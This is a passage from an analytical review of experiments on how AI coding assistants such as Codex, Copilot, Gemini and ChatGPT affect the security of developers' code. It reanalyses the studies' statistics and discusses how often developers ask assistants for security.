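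About half of the assisted participants also adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave an insecure answer, compared with 70% of those who did not. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people who are comfortable with programming tools may be more likely both to change such settings and to write secure code, so the difference doesn't show that changing the temperature helps.

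### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program. Half the students received suggestions from the model code-cushman-001 as they typed and could accept, edit or ignore them. All the students could use the internet. Three of the researchers had earlier helped show that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations contained flaws, but no developer had edited those suggestions.

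The program was written in C, which leaves memory management largely to the programmer. It stored the items as a linked list, in which each item records the memory address of the next. Writing such a program gives many opportunities for security mistakes, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for a name or using memory the program has already released.

The assisted students wrote an average of 281 lines of code, compared with 248 for the unassisted students, and did slightly better on tests of functional correctness. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment provides only weak evidence of a functional gain.

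To compare security, Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse than those of the alternative. They set the margin at 10% and tested whether they could rule out a larger increase in severe flaws per line of code in the assisted group. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% is therefore an upper limit, not an estimate of harm. Mousavi and colleagues describe the result as an increase of at most 10%, but the assisted group had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line.

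The result looks less favourable per function. By the paper's totals, the assisted students had 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function and the others had 2.09. The separate rows do not quite add up to these totals, but they also give a slightly higher rate for the assisted group. Flaws per function may be the better measure here, because a longer function with the same flaws has fewer flaws per line but is no safer. Either way the difference is small. Because the assisted students also completed more functions, they produced roughly one and a half times as many severe flaws in total.

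Sandoval and colleagues traced 564 flaws in the assisted students' code to their source. The students had written 60% of the code themselves, and that portion contained 63% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs. Solutions the researchers generated with the model alone also had about two severe flaws per function.

One common mistake was storing the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which is unsafe if the program later frees that memory. The mistake remained in the final code of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion. The model suggested it to these 24 students 230 times in total, and they accepted it 53 times. They rejected over three-quarters of the bad suggestions but still had the flaw in their final code, partly because the model kept repeating it. A high rejection rate for individual suggestions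 can therefore overstate how well a developer avoids bad advice.

### An easier and a harder task with Copilot

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023), 25 people, only two of them professionals, each solved two problems in C. They used Copilot for one problem but not the other, and had an hour for each. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to write a function that carried out transactions listed in a file. Each solution's security score was the percentage of possible flaws it avoided. The researchers scored every solution but analysed only those that compiled and passed a basic test.

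On the easier problem, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. This difference was not significant (p = 0.36), though it is the basis for the claim that Copilot helps with difficult tasks. The average scores on the harder problem correspond to 5.2 flaws per solution for the ten people with Copilot and 6.0 for the eight without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it.

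Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard problem focus on getting any solution to work and neglect security, while the quality of Copilot's code stays the same. A simpler explanation is that unaided developers make more mistakes on harder problems, which leaves more for the assistant to improve. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Copilot's apparent benefit on harder problems may not be real.

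### Why the results differ

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 | GitHub Copilot |
| Participants | 47, about 85% students | 58, nearly all students | 25, 92% students |
| Tasks | Five short tasks in three languages | One program in C | Two problems in C |
| Time | Two hours in total | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
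| Knew that security mattered | Told afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Main security measure | Share of answers rated secure | Severe flaws per line | Share of possible flaws avoided |

Asare and colleagues consider the tools the most important difference between the experiments. However, Perry and colleagues got the worst result with codex-davinci-002, which they describe as more powerful than the model in *Lost at C*, so a weaker model can't explain it. The participants are also an unlikely cause, since most participants in all three experiments were students.

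The experiments also differed in how they treated code that did not work. Perry and colleagues counted every answer, Sandoval and colleagues left out functions that did not compile, and Asare and colleagues also left out solutions that failed a basic test. This difference does not explain the conflict either, because the gap Perry and colleagues found widens if only correct answers count. Across the five tasks, 18 of the assisted group's 77 correct answers were secure (23%), compared with 19 of the other group's 37 (51%).

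The kind of task is a better explanation. Perry and colleagues' Python and JavaScript tasks mostly had a standard secure solution, such as a suitable library, which people could find on the web. People could easily accept a worse solution from the assistant instead of searching. In the shopping-list program, security depended on many small checks throughout the code, and the students made about as many mistakes as the model did. Developers who accept everything the model suggests end up with code as secure as the model's, so one would expect the assistant to reduce security in Perry and colleagues' tasks and make little difference in the shopping-list program.

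Perry and colleagues point out that they also found no clear harm in C. But the assistant in their study often answered in the wrong language, and participants never copied its output directly, so the result provides little evidence about whether assistants are safer in C.

Participants in the other two experiments also knew beforehand that security mattered, which may have made them check the suggestions more carefully. None of the researchers varied this, so its effect is unknown.

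Much of the disagreement could be due to chance. With groups of 33 and 14, Perry and colleagues needed a difference of about 45 percentage points on a single yes-or-no measure to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On the harder Copilot problem, the difference had to be about 25 points, or three flaws out of twelve. Jost and colleagues later calculated that they needed 53 people in each of three groups to detect a medium-sized effect, and no group in the early experiments was that large. All three sets of results are compatible with moderate harm on some tasks and no effect on others.

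### No test of experience

None of the three experiments tested whether the assistant's effect varied with experience. Sandoval and colleagues asked students whether they had used C or written a linked list before, but compared the assisted and unassisted groups only as wholes. Asare and colleagues did not select people by security experience and left the question for future work.

Perry and colleagues included years of programming and security classes as separate factors in their statistical model, but did not test for an interaction effect. In the pooled results, having taken no security class was associated with roughly half the odds of a secure answer, and having the assistant was associated with about the same reduction.

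Perry and colleagues' sample was too small to show whether the assistant affected people who had taken a security class differently from those who had not. Only four people in the unassisted group and ten in the assisted group had taken one. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single task only if the assistant's effects on the two kinds of participant differed by nearly 100 percentage points. Perry and colleagues warn that inexperienced developers may readily trust an assistant's output. The copying rates give this some support, but the experiment does not show that the assistant harmed inexperienced people more.

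### The popular summary

Perry and colleagues' paper became the standard source for the claim that assistants make developers write insecure code. The title of Schneier (2024), *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, states the claim without a date or a model. TechRadar's *AI isn't really helping coders write better or more secure code* named Copilot and Facebook's InCoder among the assistants that participants had used, but the study's only assistant was codex-davinci-002, which participants used through the researchers' own program. As recently as 2026, Bappy and colleagues cited the finding to suggest that assistants may be changing how developers think about security.

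The summary leaves out that the comparison group in Perry and colleagues' study could search the web. Participants did worse with an assistant and the web than with the web alone, and the study does not show how they would have done with no help. The summary also leaves out the C task and the other two experiments, neither of which found significant harm.

Some early coverage was more careful. SoS-VO's *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, reported Srivastava's view that the findings were not a complete condemnation of such tools and that the participants lacked the skills to recognise vulnerabilities. The Hindu relayed advice that developers should be concerned when they use assistants outside their expertise, and should double-check the output even when working within it.

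The models' age is now the largest omission. In the database task, the assistant based on codex-davinci-002 often wrote code open to SQL injection. The models in Veracode's most recent test avoided that flaw in about 84% of answers. In January 2024, a reader commenting on Schneier's post had already limited the claim to "today's programmers using today's AI assistants".

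## An experiment with 159 freelance developers and Gemini

The three early experiments tested small groups, mostly students, with models that are now obsolete. In March 2026, Jost and colleagues published a larger experiment with 159 freelance developers and a newer assistant, Google's Gemini. They concluded that programming experience makes code more secure and that Gemini cannot fully replace that experience. Their results give modest support to the first conclusion and very little to the second.

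### An unfinished website

Jost and colleagues recruited the developers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and paid them $60 each. The advertisement did not mention security. Participants had 48 hours to complete a small web application written with Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. The application let users register, log in and keep a list of links to their own websites. In the instructions, the researchers asked participants to pay attention to security and added that users would later be able to make their lists public.

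Each of the three groups had 53 people. One group worked without an assistant, one used the free version of Gemini and one used the paid version. Everyone could search the web. Participants worked on their own computers, so the researchers could not check that they followed the rules. If people in the unassisted group secretly used assistants, Gemini's effect would look smaller than it was.

Jost and colleagues do not give Gemini's version number or the dates of the experiment. In their instructions, they call the paid tool Gemini Advanced, a name that Google dropped in May 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces ‘AI Pro’ and new $250/month ‘Ultra’ subscription* (2025). Participants therefore probably used models from 2024 or early 2025, which Google has since replaced.

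### Two requirements out of five

The security score ran from 0 to 5, with one point for storing passwords safely and one for preventing each of the four weaknesses in the registration form example. Jost and colleagues scored only the 138 solutions that worked. The table shows the percentage of those solutions that had each weakness.

| | No assistant | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
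| Working solutions | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average security score | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Missing input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

All three groups did badly, meeting about two requirements out of five on average. The clearest improvement was in password storage, which was insecure in 19 of the 47 solutions without Gemini and 17 of the 91 with it. If Gemini had no effect, a difference this large would arise only about 1% of the time. Comparing five weaknesses makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

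Password storage accounts for nearly half of the paid group's advantage over the unassisted group and for most of the free group's. The free group also did better on SQL injection, but it did worse by about as much on cross-site scripting and input validation. Veracode's benchmark showed a similar pattern, in which models usually got cryptography and database commands right but seldom prevented cross-site scripting.

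This pattern also resembles what the developers knew about security. When the researchers asked which security practices they had followed, 47 answers mentioned hashing and 19 mentioned preventing SQL injection. Only nine participants mentioned input validation, four mentioned request forgery and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Gemini may have helped most with passwords because it was better at them or because developers knew to ask about them. The researchers collected only the finished code and a questionnaire, not the prompts, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

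The task may have contributed to the high rate of cross-site scripting. Flask's page templates neutralise most input automatically, but according to Flask's *Security Considerations*, they do not make link addresses safe. An attacker can enter code as the address, and the browser runs it when someone clicks the link. An application that displays users' links is exposed to this attack, and a developer who relies on the automatic protection would miss it.

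### The solutions without a score

The security scores cover 138 of the 189 people assigned to groups, because Jost and colleagues excluded 30 after assignment and another 21 submitted programs that did not work. Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues (2002) argue in *Post-randomisation exclusions* that medical researchers can safely leave out patients who were never eligible, provided that whoever decides this does not know which treatment each patient received. They say researchers should not leave anyone out for a reason that the treatment could have influenced.

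The 30 exclusions may be harmless by this standard if the reasons for them had nothing to do with Gemini. The 21 failed programs are a bigger problem because an assistant can easily affect whether code works. Six people in the unassisted group submitted a program that did not work, compared with 12 in the free group and three in the paid group. Differences this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

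The resulting bias could go in either direction. If the free version led weaker developers to submit broken programs, the developers left in the free group were stronger than those they were compared with. If the paid version helped weaker developers finish, their working but insecure programs lowered the paid group's average.

If every failed program gets a score of zero, the averages become 1.60 without an assistant, 1.60 with free Gemini and 2.13 with paid Gemini. The free version's advantage disappears, while the paid version's grows from 0.45 to 0.53 points. The result for the free version therefore depends on how researchers treat code that does not work. Zero is a harsh score for a program that nobody would put online, so these averages are not better than the published ones.

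### One comparison with two p-values

Jost and colleagues analysed the scores with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of meeting a security requirement. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.67. Their model was:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁·free + β₂·paid + β₃·security experience + β₄·programming experience + β₅·self-efficacy + β₆·workload

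"Free" and "paid" each equal 1 for people in the group of that name and 0 for everyone else. Security experience equals 1 for anyone who reported some. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence in their own security skills, and workload is how demanding the person found the task. Each β is the effect of one factor when the others stay the same.

In the paper's table of results, paid Gemini multiplies the odds by 1.54, with a p-value of 0.025. Although this is below the usual threshold of 0.05, Jost and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups because three groups allow three comparisons (free with none, paid with none, and free with paid). If Gemini made no difference, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time.

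The researchers therefore used Tukey's method, which sets a stricter standard for each pair so that the risk of any false alarm stays at 5%. The odds ratio is still 1.54, but the p-value rises to 0.065. A single test of whether the three groups differ at all gives a p-value of 0.077. The correction is reasonable because the researchers' hypothesis was about differences among all three groups, not the paid version in particular.

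The result still falls just short of statistical significance. After the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.98 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with no effect and with more than a doubling of the odds. The p-values may also be slightly too high because the scores varied less than the model assumes, and allowing for this would bring the corrected p-value close to 0.05. The experiment does not show that paid Gemini improves security, but it gives even less reason to think that paid Gemini makes no difference.

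After adjusting for the other factors, Jost and colleagues estimate that the unassisted group met 36% of the requirements and the paid group 46%. They give a 95% interval of 5.8 to 14.9 percentage points for this difference, which is too narrow for their p-value of 0.06. The interval seems to extend only one standard error on each side of the estimate. A 95% interval should extend almost two, which would give about 1 to 19 points before any correction for multiple comparisons.

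Adjusting for self-efficacy and workload could also distort the model's estimate of Gemini's effect, because participants rated both after the task and Gemini may have affected their ratings. The paid group, for example, found the work less demanding than the others did. Adjusting for something that Gemini changed can hide part of its effect or exaggerate it. The distortion is probably small, since neither factor was clearly related to the scores.

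### Five more years of programming

Participants had programmed for an average of almost seven years, with a range of one to 40 years. Jost and colleagues report in the text of their paper that an increase of one standard deviation in programming experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of meeting a requirement by 1.43, but the figure in their table is 1.23. Both figures remain in the revised version, which they posted on 17 March 2026, a day after the original.

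The table's odds ratio is more believable. It fits the standard error and p-value next to it, and elsewhere in the text the researchers describe a 23% increase in the odds. They pair the higher figure, 1.43, with a prediction that a developer of average experience meets 30% of the requirements, although their participants met 41%. That figure may be left over from an earlier analysis.

With an odds ratio of 1.23, a typical developer with five more years of programming would meet about 46% of the requirements instead of 41%, a difference of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The link is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but it is weak, since experience accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. The researchers could not assign developers different amounts of experience, so other differences between less and more experienced developers may explain some of the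 link.

Jost and colleagues concluded that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience, mainly because experience had a significant effect and Gemini did not. This compares the two effects' p-values, but the claim is about their sizes. Paid Gemini's estimated effect was larger than that of one step of experience, since its odds ratio of 1.54 is about the same as that of two steps (1.23 × 1.23 = 1.51). According to their model, a developer with about two years' experience and paid Gemini would meet 41% of the requirements, the same as a developer with about 12 years' experience and no assistant.

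Both estimates are too uncertain to show that paid Gemini helps as much as ten years of practice, but they also give no reason to believe that it helps less. Better evidence for the claim would be that experience makes a difference even among Gemini users, which the researchers did not test separately.

The experiment supports a weaker version of the claim. People who used Gemini still missed more than half of the requirements, so a company would take a serious risk by relying on it instead of security testing and code review. Relying on developers' experience instead of those checks would also be a serious risk. Jost and colleagues also warn that companies that replace junior developers with assistants may later run short of experienced ones. This is plausible, but a two-day task is too short to test it.

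### Who gained more from Gemini

The regression does not test whether Gemini helps novices more than experienced developers. That would require an interaction term that multiplies two of the factors, such as β₇·(paid × programming experience). Without one, the odds ratio for paid Gemini is 1.54 for both a beginner and someone with 20 years' experience. Jost and colleagues have not released participants' solutions or answers, to protect their privacy, so other researchers cannot add the term themselves.

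The paper does report the average scores of people with and without security experience. These scores can be used to estimate one interaction effect, for security experience rather than programming experience, but the paper does not include this calculation.

| Own calculation from the published averages | No assistant | Paid Gemini | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20 people) | 2.68 (19 people) | 0.88 | 0.39 |
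| Some security experience | 1.81 (27 people) | 2.00 (31 people) | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Tested separately, the gain of 0.88 is significant (p = 0.02) and the gain of 0.19 is not (p = 0.5). As in the earlier example of hypothetical novices and experts, this does not show that the two gains differ.

Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, test the difference between two effects directly, by dividing it by its own standard error. The squared standard error of an average is the variance divided by the number of people, and the squared standard errors of independent averages add up. With the published variances, this gives:

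1.22/20 + 1.67/19 + 1.54/27 + 0.80/31 = 0.232

The square root is 0.48, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.48, or −0.25 to 1.63, and the p-value is about 0.15. People without security experience may have gained as much as 1.6 points more than the others, or the others may have gained up to 0.25 points more. This is weak evidence that people without security experience gained more.

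The results for the free version give even less support, because the two groups' gains were almost equal. People without security experience scored 0.32 points higher with it than without an assistant, and people with security experience scored 0.23 points higher. When both versions of Gemini are combined, the gains differed by 0.41 points, with an interval from −0.38 to 1.20.

The experiment was too small for this question. It would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.69 points. An 80% chance would require around 370 people in the unassisted and paid groups together, compared with the 97 whose solutions the researchers scored. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) warns against looking to interactions for a result after failing to find an expected overall effect. In Gelman's example of a study only large enough to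 detect the overall effect, interaction estimates that reach significance are more than three times too large on average.

Both groups scored almost the same without an assistant (1.80 and 1.81), so the difference, if it is real, would have to come from how they used Gemini rather than from a lower starting point. Jost and colleagues suggest that people without security experience may have relied on Gemini more or asked it more specific questions about security. They could not check either idea because they did not have the prompts.

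They also suggest that people with security experience may be overconfident and pay less attention, since this group had slightly lower scores overall. But general overconfidence should also have lowered their scores when they worked alone, and it did not. Overconfidence could explain the pattern only if it made this group reject good advice from Gemini.

The equal scores without an assistant also raise doubts about the measure of security background, which put every kind of background into one category. Even a clear difference between these groups would therefore be weak evidence about security experts.

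### Checking Gemini's code

Participants' comments include examples of good and bad reliance. One developer noticed that Gemini's first version of the registration page stored passwords in plaintext, and said it was "not safe to trust code generated by Gemini blindly". Another thought Gemini had inserted values into a database command incorrectly and changed the code, then found out that Gemini had been right. This was under-reliance, at least until the developer discovered the mistake. A third got sound advice to hash passwords and validate input, but found it confusing and could not implement it properly.

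Some participants trusted Gemini because they could not judge its output. One said they were "not knowledgeable enough about security" to tell whether the code was insecure. Another reasoned that the paid version "must generate good code, right?" Such uncritical acceptance could raise a novice's score without improving their judgement, but only three answers gave a lack of knowledge as a reason for trust.

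Far more participants said they checked Gemini's suggestions. Forty-one trusted the suggestions because they could verify them with their own knowledge or other sources, and 24 checked because they did not trust the suggestions. Participants who trusted the suggestions and those who did not described similar behaviour, which is another reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of reliance. On average, participants rated their trust in Gemini to write secure code at 4.2 out of 7 for the free version and 4.1 for the paid version.

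Jost and colleagues think this checking may explain why developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. It can only be part of the explanation, because their estimate also includes the unassisted group, which had no Gemini output to check.

All three groups were too confident in the security of their solutions, rating it 5.2 out of 7 without an assistant, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security. In this experiment, the groups with Gemini were only slightly more confident, and their solutions also scored slightly higher for security.

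Developers also find only the problems they think to look for, even when they check carefully. Dozens of participants said they had verified Gemini's suggestions, but only four people in the whole survey reported taking any measure against cross-site request forgery, and more than 90% of the working programs were vulnerable to it.

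## Whether developers ask for security when they use an assistant

Jost and colleagues had no record of what developers asked Gemini. Other researchers have studied this by varying the instructions they gave developers and by reading what developers typed. Most developers in these studies did not ask for security unless told to.

### Passwords before assistants

In May 2017, Naiakshina and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to finish the registration page of a social network in Java. They asked ten of the students to store users' passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java tools. None of the uninstructed students protected the passwords. Seven of the ten instructed students used at least a hash function, and four of them scored six out of seven for security, which the researchers considered industry standard. The scale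 included points for hashing, a random salt and a slow function. The seventh point was for a function such as Argon2, which also needs a lot of memory and so makes guessing passwords harder.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. One uninstructed student gave themselves the highest possible rating for knowledge of password storage but stored the passwords unprotected. The student with the lowest overall rating for security expertise was in the instructed group and scored six. In a pilot, some uninstructed students knew how to protect the passwords but went back to do it only after they had finished the task and seen questions about password storage in a questionnaire.

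*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Of the 20 who were told to protect the passwords, 12 did. Of the 20 who were not told, only two tried, and neither succeeded. Eight of the students who were not told did not know that hashing and salting were important, but others said that they had put functionality first or that security was not part of the task. Some may not have cared about the passwords because the users were imaginary.

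Professional developers made the same omission. Sophos News (2019) reported on a later study of 43 freelancers, 18 of whom first submitted a program that stored passwords in plaintext. The researchers had not asked 15 of those 18 for secure storage. One of the 15 asked whether secure storage was necessary, then submitted a plaintext version before the researchers replied.

### Four sets of instructions

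In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task now that assistants are common. They gave participants an instruction to use an assistant, an instruction to store passwords securely, both, or neither. Everyone could use the internet, including assistants. They tested 21 students in a laboratory between August and November 2023 and 80 freelancers online between February and June 2024. Participants chose their own assistant, usually ChatGPT, and the models they used are now at least two years old.

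The freelancers had developed software for an average of nine years. If a freelancer submitted a program that stored passwords in plaintext, the researchers asked them to revise it to store passwords securely. The table shows the results before and after this request. Two programs did not work and have no score.

| Instruction to freelancers | Used an assistant | Hashed passwords at first | Average score at first (0–7) | Average final score |
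|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an assistant | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher at first than both groups without it, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction to use an assistant made no significant difference.

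The paper does not give each instruction's effect across all four groups, but these effects can also be estimated from the published scores. The security instruction added about 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.9). The instruction to use an assistant lowered the score by about 0.8 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.2.

Yardim and colleagues conclude that telling developers to use an assistant did not weaken the effect of the security instruction. On average, the security instruction added 3.0 points when developers were also told to use an assistant and 2.7 points when they were not. However, the interval for the difference between these gains runs from −1.8 to 2.3, so the experiment could have missed a substantial weakening.

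The reminder had its most striking effect on the 14 freelancers who used an assistant as instructed, received no security instruction and submitted a working program. Although their assistants were available throughout, 12 of them stored the passwords in plaintext at first, and the group's average score was 0.43. After the reminder, 11 of the 12 added a hash function and the average rose to 4.14.

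The reminder also raised scores without an assistant, from 1.38 to 4.92 among freelancers who had received no instructions. But the final scores are a poor basis for comparing the four groups, because only people who had submitted plaintext got a second chance. A freelancer whose first version used a fast hash without a salt, worth two points, received no reminder and kept that score.

### Who chose to use an assistant

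Yardim and colleagues also compared freelancers who did and did not use an assistant, and concluded that assistants improve security when developers have suitable instructions. Among freelancers with both instructions, the initial average was 4.62 for the 13 who used an assistant and 0.86 for the seven who did not, a significant difference (p = 0.014).

This comparison is weak because the freelancers decided whether to use an assistant. The seven non-users disregarded a direct instruction to use one, and six of them also submitted passwords in plaintext despite a direct instruction to protect the passwords. They may have read the task carelessly. Yardim and colleagues reply that three of the six believed their plaintext versions were secure, which weakens that explanation but does not rule it out.

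The gap between assistant users and non-users almost disappears among freelancers who had not been told to use an assistant. With only the security instruction, users averaged 4.18 and non-users 3.72. With no instructions, users averaged 1.00 and non-users 1.38. The randomly assigned groups show no benefit either, since freelancers given both instructions scored lower than those given only the security instruction. This comparison is a weak test of assistants themselves, because the instruction to use one raised the number of users only from 11 to 13.

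Freelancers in 2024 also scored higher than those in the 2019 study, who averaged 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. Yardim and colleagues see this as a sign that assistants helped, but the 2024 freelancers who reported using no assistant exceeded the 2019 averages by almost as much as those who reported using one, or by more. Unless many of them used assistants without reporting it, most of the rise must have another cause, such as the different recruitment website or greater awareness of password security.

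### Students and freelancers

Treating the students in this research as novices and the freelancers as experienced developers would be misleading, given their average scores.

| Instruction | Students | Freelancers, at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Use an assistant | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Both | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The freelancers did better in two groups and the students in the other two. With only five or six students in each group, one person can change the average considerably. The average of 2.4 comes from five students, of whom one scored five, one scored seven and three scored zero.

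The two samples differed in much more than experience. The students worked in a laboratory while the researchers recorded their screens, and some thought that using an assistant might be against the rules. One student tried to open ChatGPT on a personal tablet. The freelancers worked remotely, several months later, with a wider choice of programming tools and assistants.

Technical problems, mostly with setting up the database and server, prevented many students from reaching the security part of the task. Only eight of the 21 students got the registration page to work, compared with 78 of the 80 freelancers. Two students given the security instruction said they never got far enough to deal with passwords. The students in that group also had the least experience with the required tools, which may explain why they scored so much lower than the freelancers. A fair test would give novices and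 experienced developers the same task in the same setting at the same time. Yardim and colleagues recorded how many years each freelancer had programmed, but neither hypothesis they tested concerned experience.

### Two Java tasks with Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues published an experiment in July 2026 with 44 professional developers who had at least a year of Java experience. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and a different task without assistance. The researchers varied the task order and which task came with Copilot, and they told all the developers that both functional correctness and security would be evaluated.

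In the easier task, developers wrote a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 solutions worked, and developers took an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. In the harder task, the application had to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, a system that lets an application access someone's data at another company without receiving their password. Twenty of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working solution (91%), compared with 10 of the 22 without it (45%), a statistically significant difference.

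No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. All 44 encrypted connections lacked a hostname check, which confirms that the certificate belongs to the server the program meant to contact. Without it, an attacker can intercept the connection by presenting a certificate for a different server. Most solutions also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version (19 of 22 without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it). Counting an unspecified version as a flaw is strict, because the risk depends on the Java installation's defaults.

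These results do not rule out an effect of Copilot on security. Every solution failed, so the share of fully secure solutions could not reveal a difference between groups. Most individual flaws were also uninformative because they appeared in every solution or in very few. However, Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs, all of them insecure. In real work, that could mean more vulnerable software in use, much as Stack Overflow mainly added insecure solutions in the experiment with Android developers.

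The experiment also doesn't show whether experience protects developers from these flaws. More experienced programmers and those who had used the library before were significantly more likely to get OAuth working, but none of them made it fully secure.

Most developers nevertheless thought they had solved the task securely. The published percentages correspond to 31 of 44 who agreed or strongly agreed that they had done so with Copilot, and 31 of 44 without it. Only three with Copilot and eight without it said that their solution was insecure. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect, so the second difference is not good evidence that Copilot makes people less aware of problems.

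### Seven mentions of security

Mousavi and colleagues read everything the 44 developers typed to Copilot. Only seven mentioned security, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. The code Copilot wrote in response to those copied descriptions still had one or two of the three possible flaws in the encrypted connection.

The other two developers raised security deliberately. One finished a working OAuth solution and asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot recommended encrypted storage for the access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, but the developer ended the task without making the change. The other began by telling Copilot that it was a security expert. The code it first gave still accepted any server's certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot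 corrected the code.

The researchers then tested whether a similar request would have helped everyone else. They reopened the 38 Copilot conversations that were still available and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices".

| Flaw | Response to the added request |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified protocol version | Fixed in 13 of 14 cases |
| Accepting any certificate | Fixed in the only case |
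| Missing hostname check | Fixed in 42% of cases, recommended in about a quarter |
| Unencrypted storage of OAuth secrets and tokens | Advice given, but no adequate fix |
| Three missing OAuth protections | Neither fixed nor mentioned |

The first missing OAuth protection was a random value that the application sends with its request and checks in the reply to prevent cross-site request forgery. The second, PKCE, proves that the application collecting the access token is the one that asked for it. The third was a check on the identity of the company providing the data. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that Copilot omitted these because OAuth is complex and public code commonly contains insecure examples.

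A security request can therefore correct a flaw only if the model can recognise it. The developers' failure to ask was a large part of the problem with the encrypted connection. Asking would have changed little for OAuth, and a list of other improvements might have reassured the developer. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might recognise more of these flaws.

The researchers ran this test themselves, so it shows what Copilot would have proposed but not whether developers would have accepted it. They did not try a request that didn't mention security, such as asking Copilot to check the code again, which might have fixed some of the flaws. The results do fit Kabanov's benchmark, where a separate security review after the coding helped much more than a general instruction.

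### Advice that never reaches the code

An assistant that can give the right security advice can still produce an insecure program, because nobody asks for the advice or the developer leaves it out. Yardim and colleagues' screen recordings of students show several ways this happens.

One student, who was not given the security instruction, asked ChatGPT about validating passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt among several suggestions about functionality, and the student used every suggestion except bcrypt. Another student, who was given the security instruction, received unrequested advice to hash and salt the passwords but kept trying to make the program work and never did either.

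A third student asked about hashing, and ChatGPT suggested bcrypt with a salt and gave example code. The student could not get the bcrypt library to load, so they asked how to hash a password without adding libraries. This second request did not mention salt or security, and the new answer used SHA-256, a fast hash function, without a salt. The student submitted that version. Yardim and colleagues suggest that assistants should warn developers who ask for a weaker fallback like this.

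The formula for the gain from advice used a single number, m, for the chance that an assistant's advice is secure. These examples suggest splitting it in two. Let m₁ be the chance of secure advice when the developer asks for security, m₀ the chance when the developer does not, and a the chance that the developer asks. Then:

m = a·m₁ + (1−a)·m₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's advice is secure 90% of the time when a developer asks for security (m₁ = 0.9) and 20% of the time otherwise (m₀ = 0.2). A novice who asks 10% of the time gets secure advice on 27% of decisions, and an expert who asks half the time gets it on 55%. If both accept all the advice without checking it, the expert's code is about twice as likely to be secure. Experience could therefore improve security even if its only effect were to make developers ask more often. The expert's advantage equals the difference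 in how often the two ask (a) multiplied by the difference between m₁ and m₀, so it would disappear if the assistant were equally secure whether or not anyone asked, or if an employer's instruction made everyone ask.

Developers can ask for security without understanding the answer. Two students given both instructions did not know what salting was, but salted the passwords because ChatGPT's example did. One of them still could not explain it when interviewed later. The instruction and the assistant together led to a better program, but there was little sign of better judgement. Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust assistants' security suggestions, but only two checked every piece of code before using it.

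### Whether experienced developers ask more

The two developers who deliberately raised security with Copilot both rated their familiarity with the relevant security protocols as high or very high. This is the most direct evidence that security experience leads people to ask, but it comes from only two people. If half of the 44 developers had rated themselves that highly, two picked at random would both have such ratings about a quarter of the time. Mousavi and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

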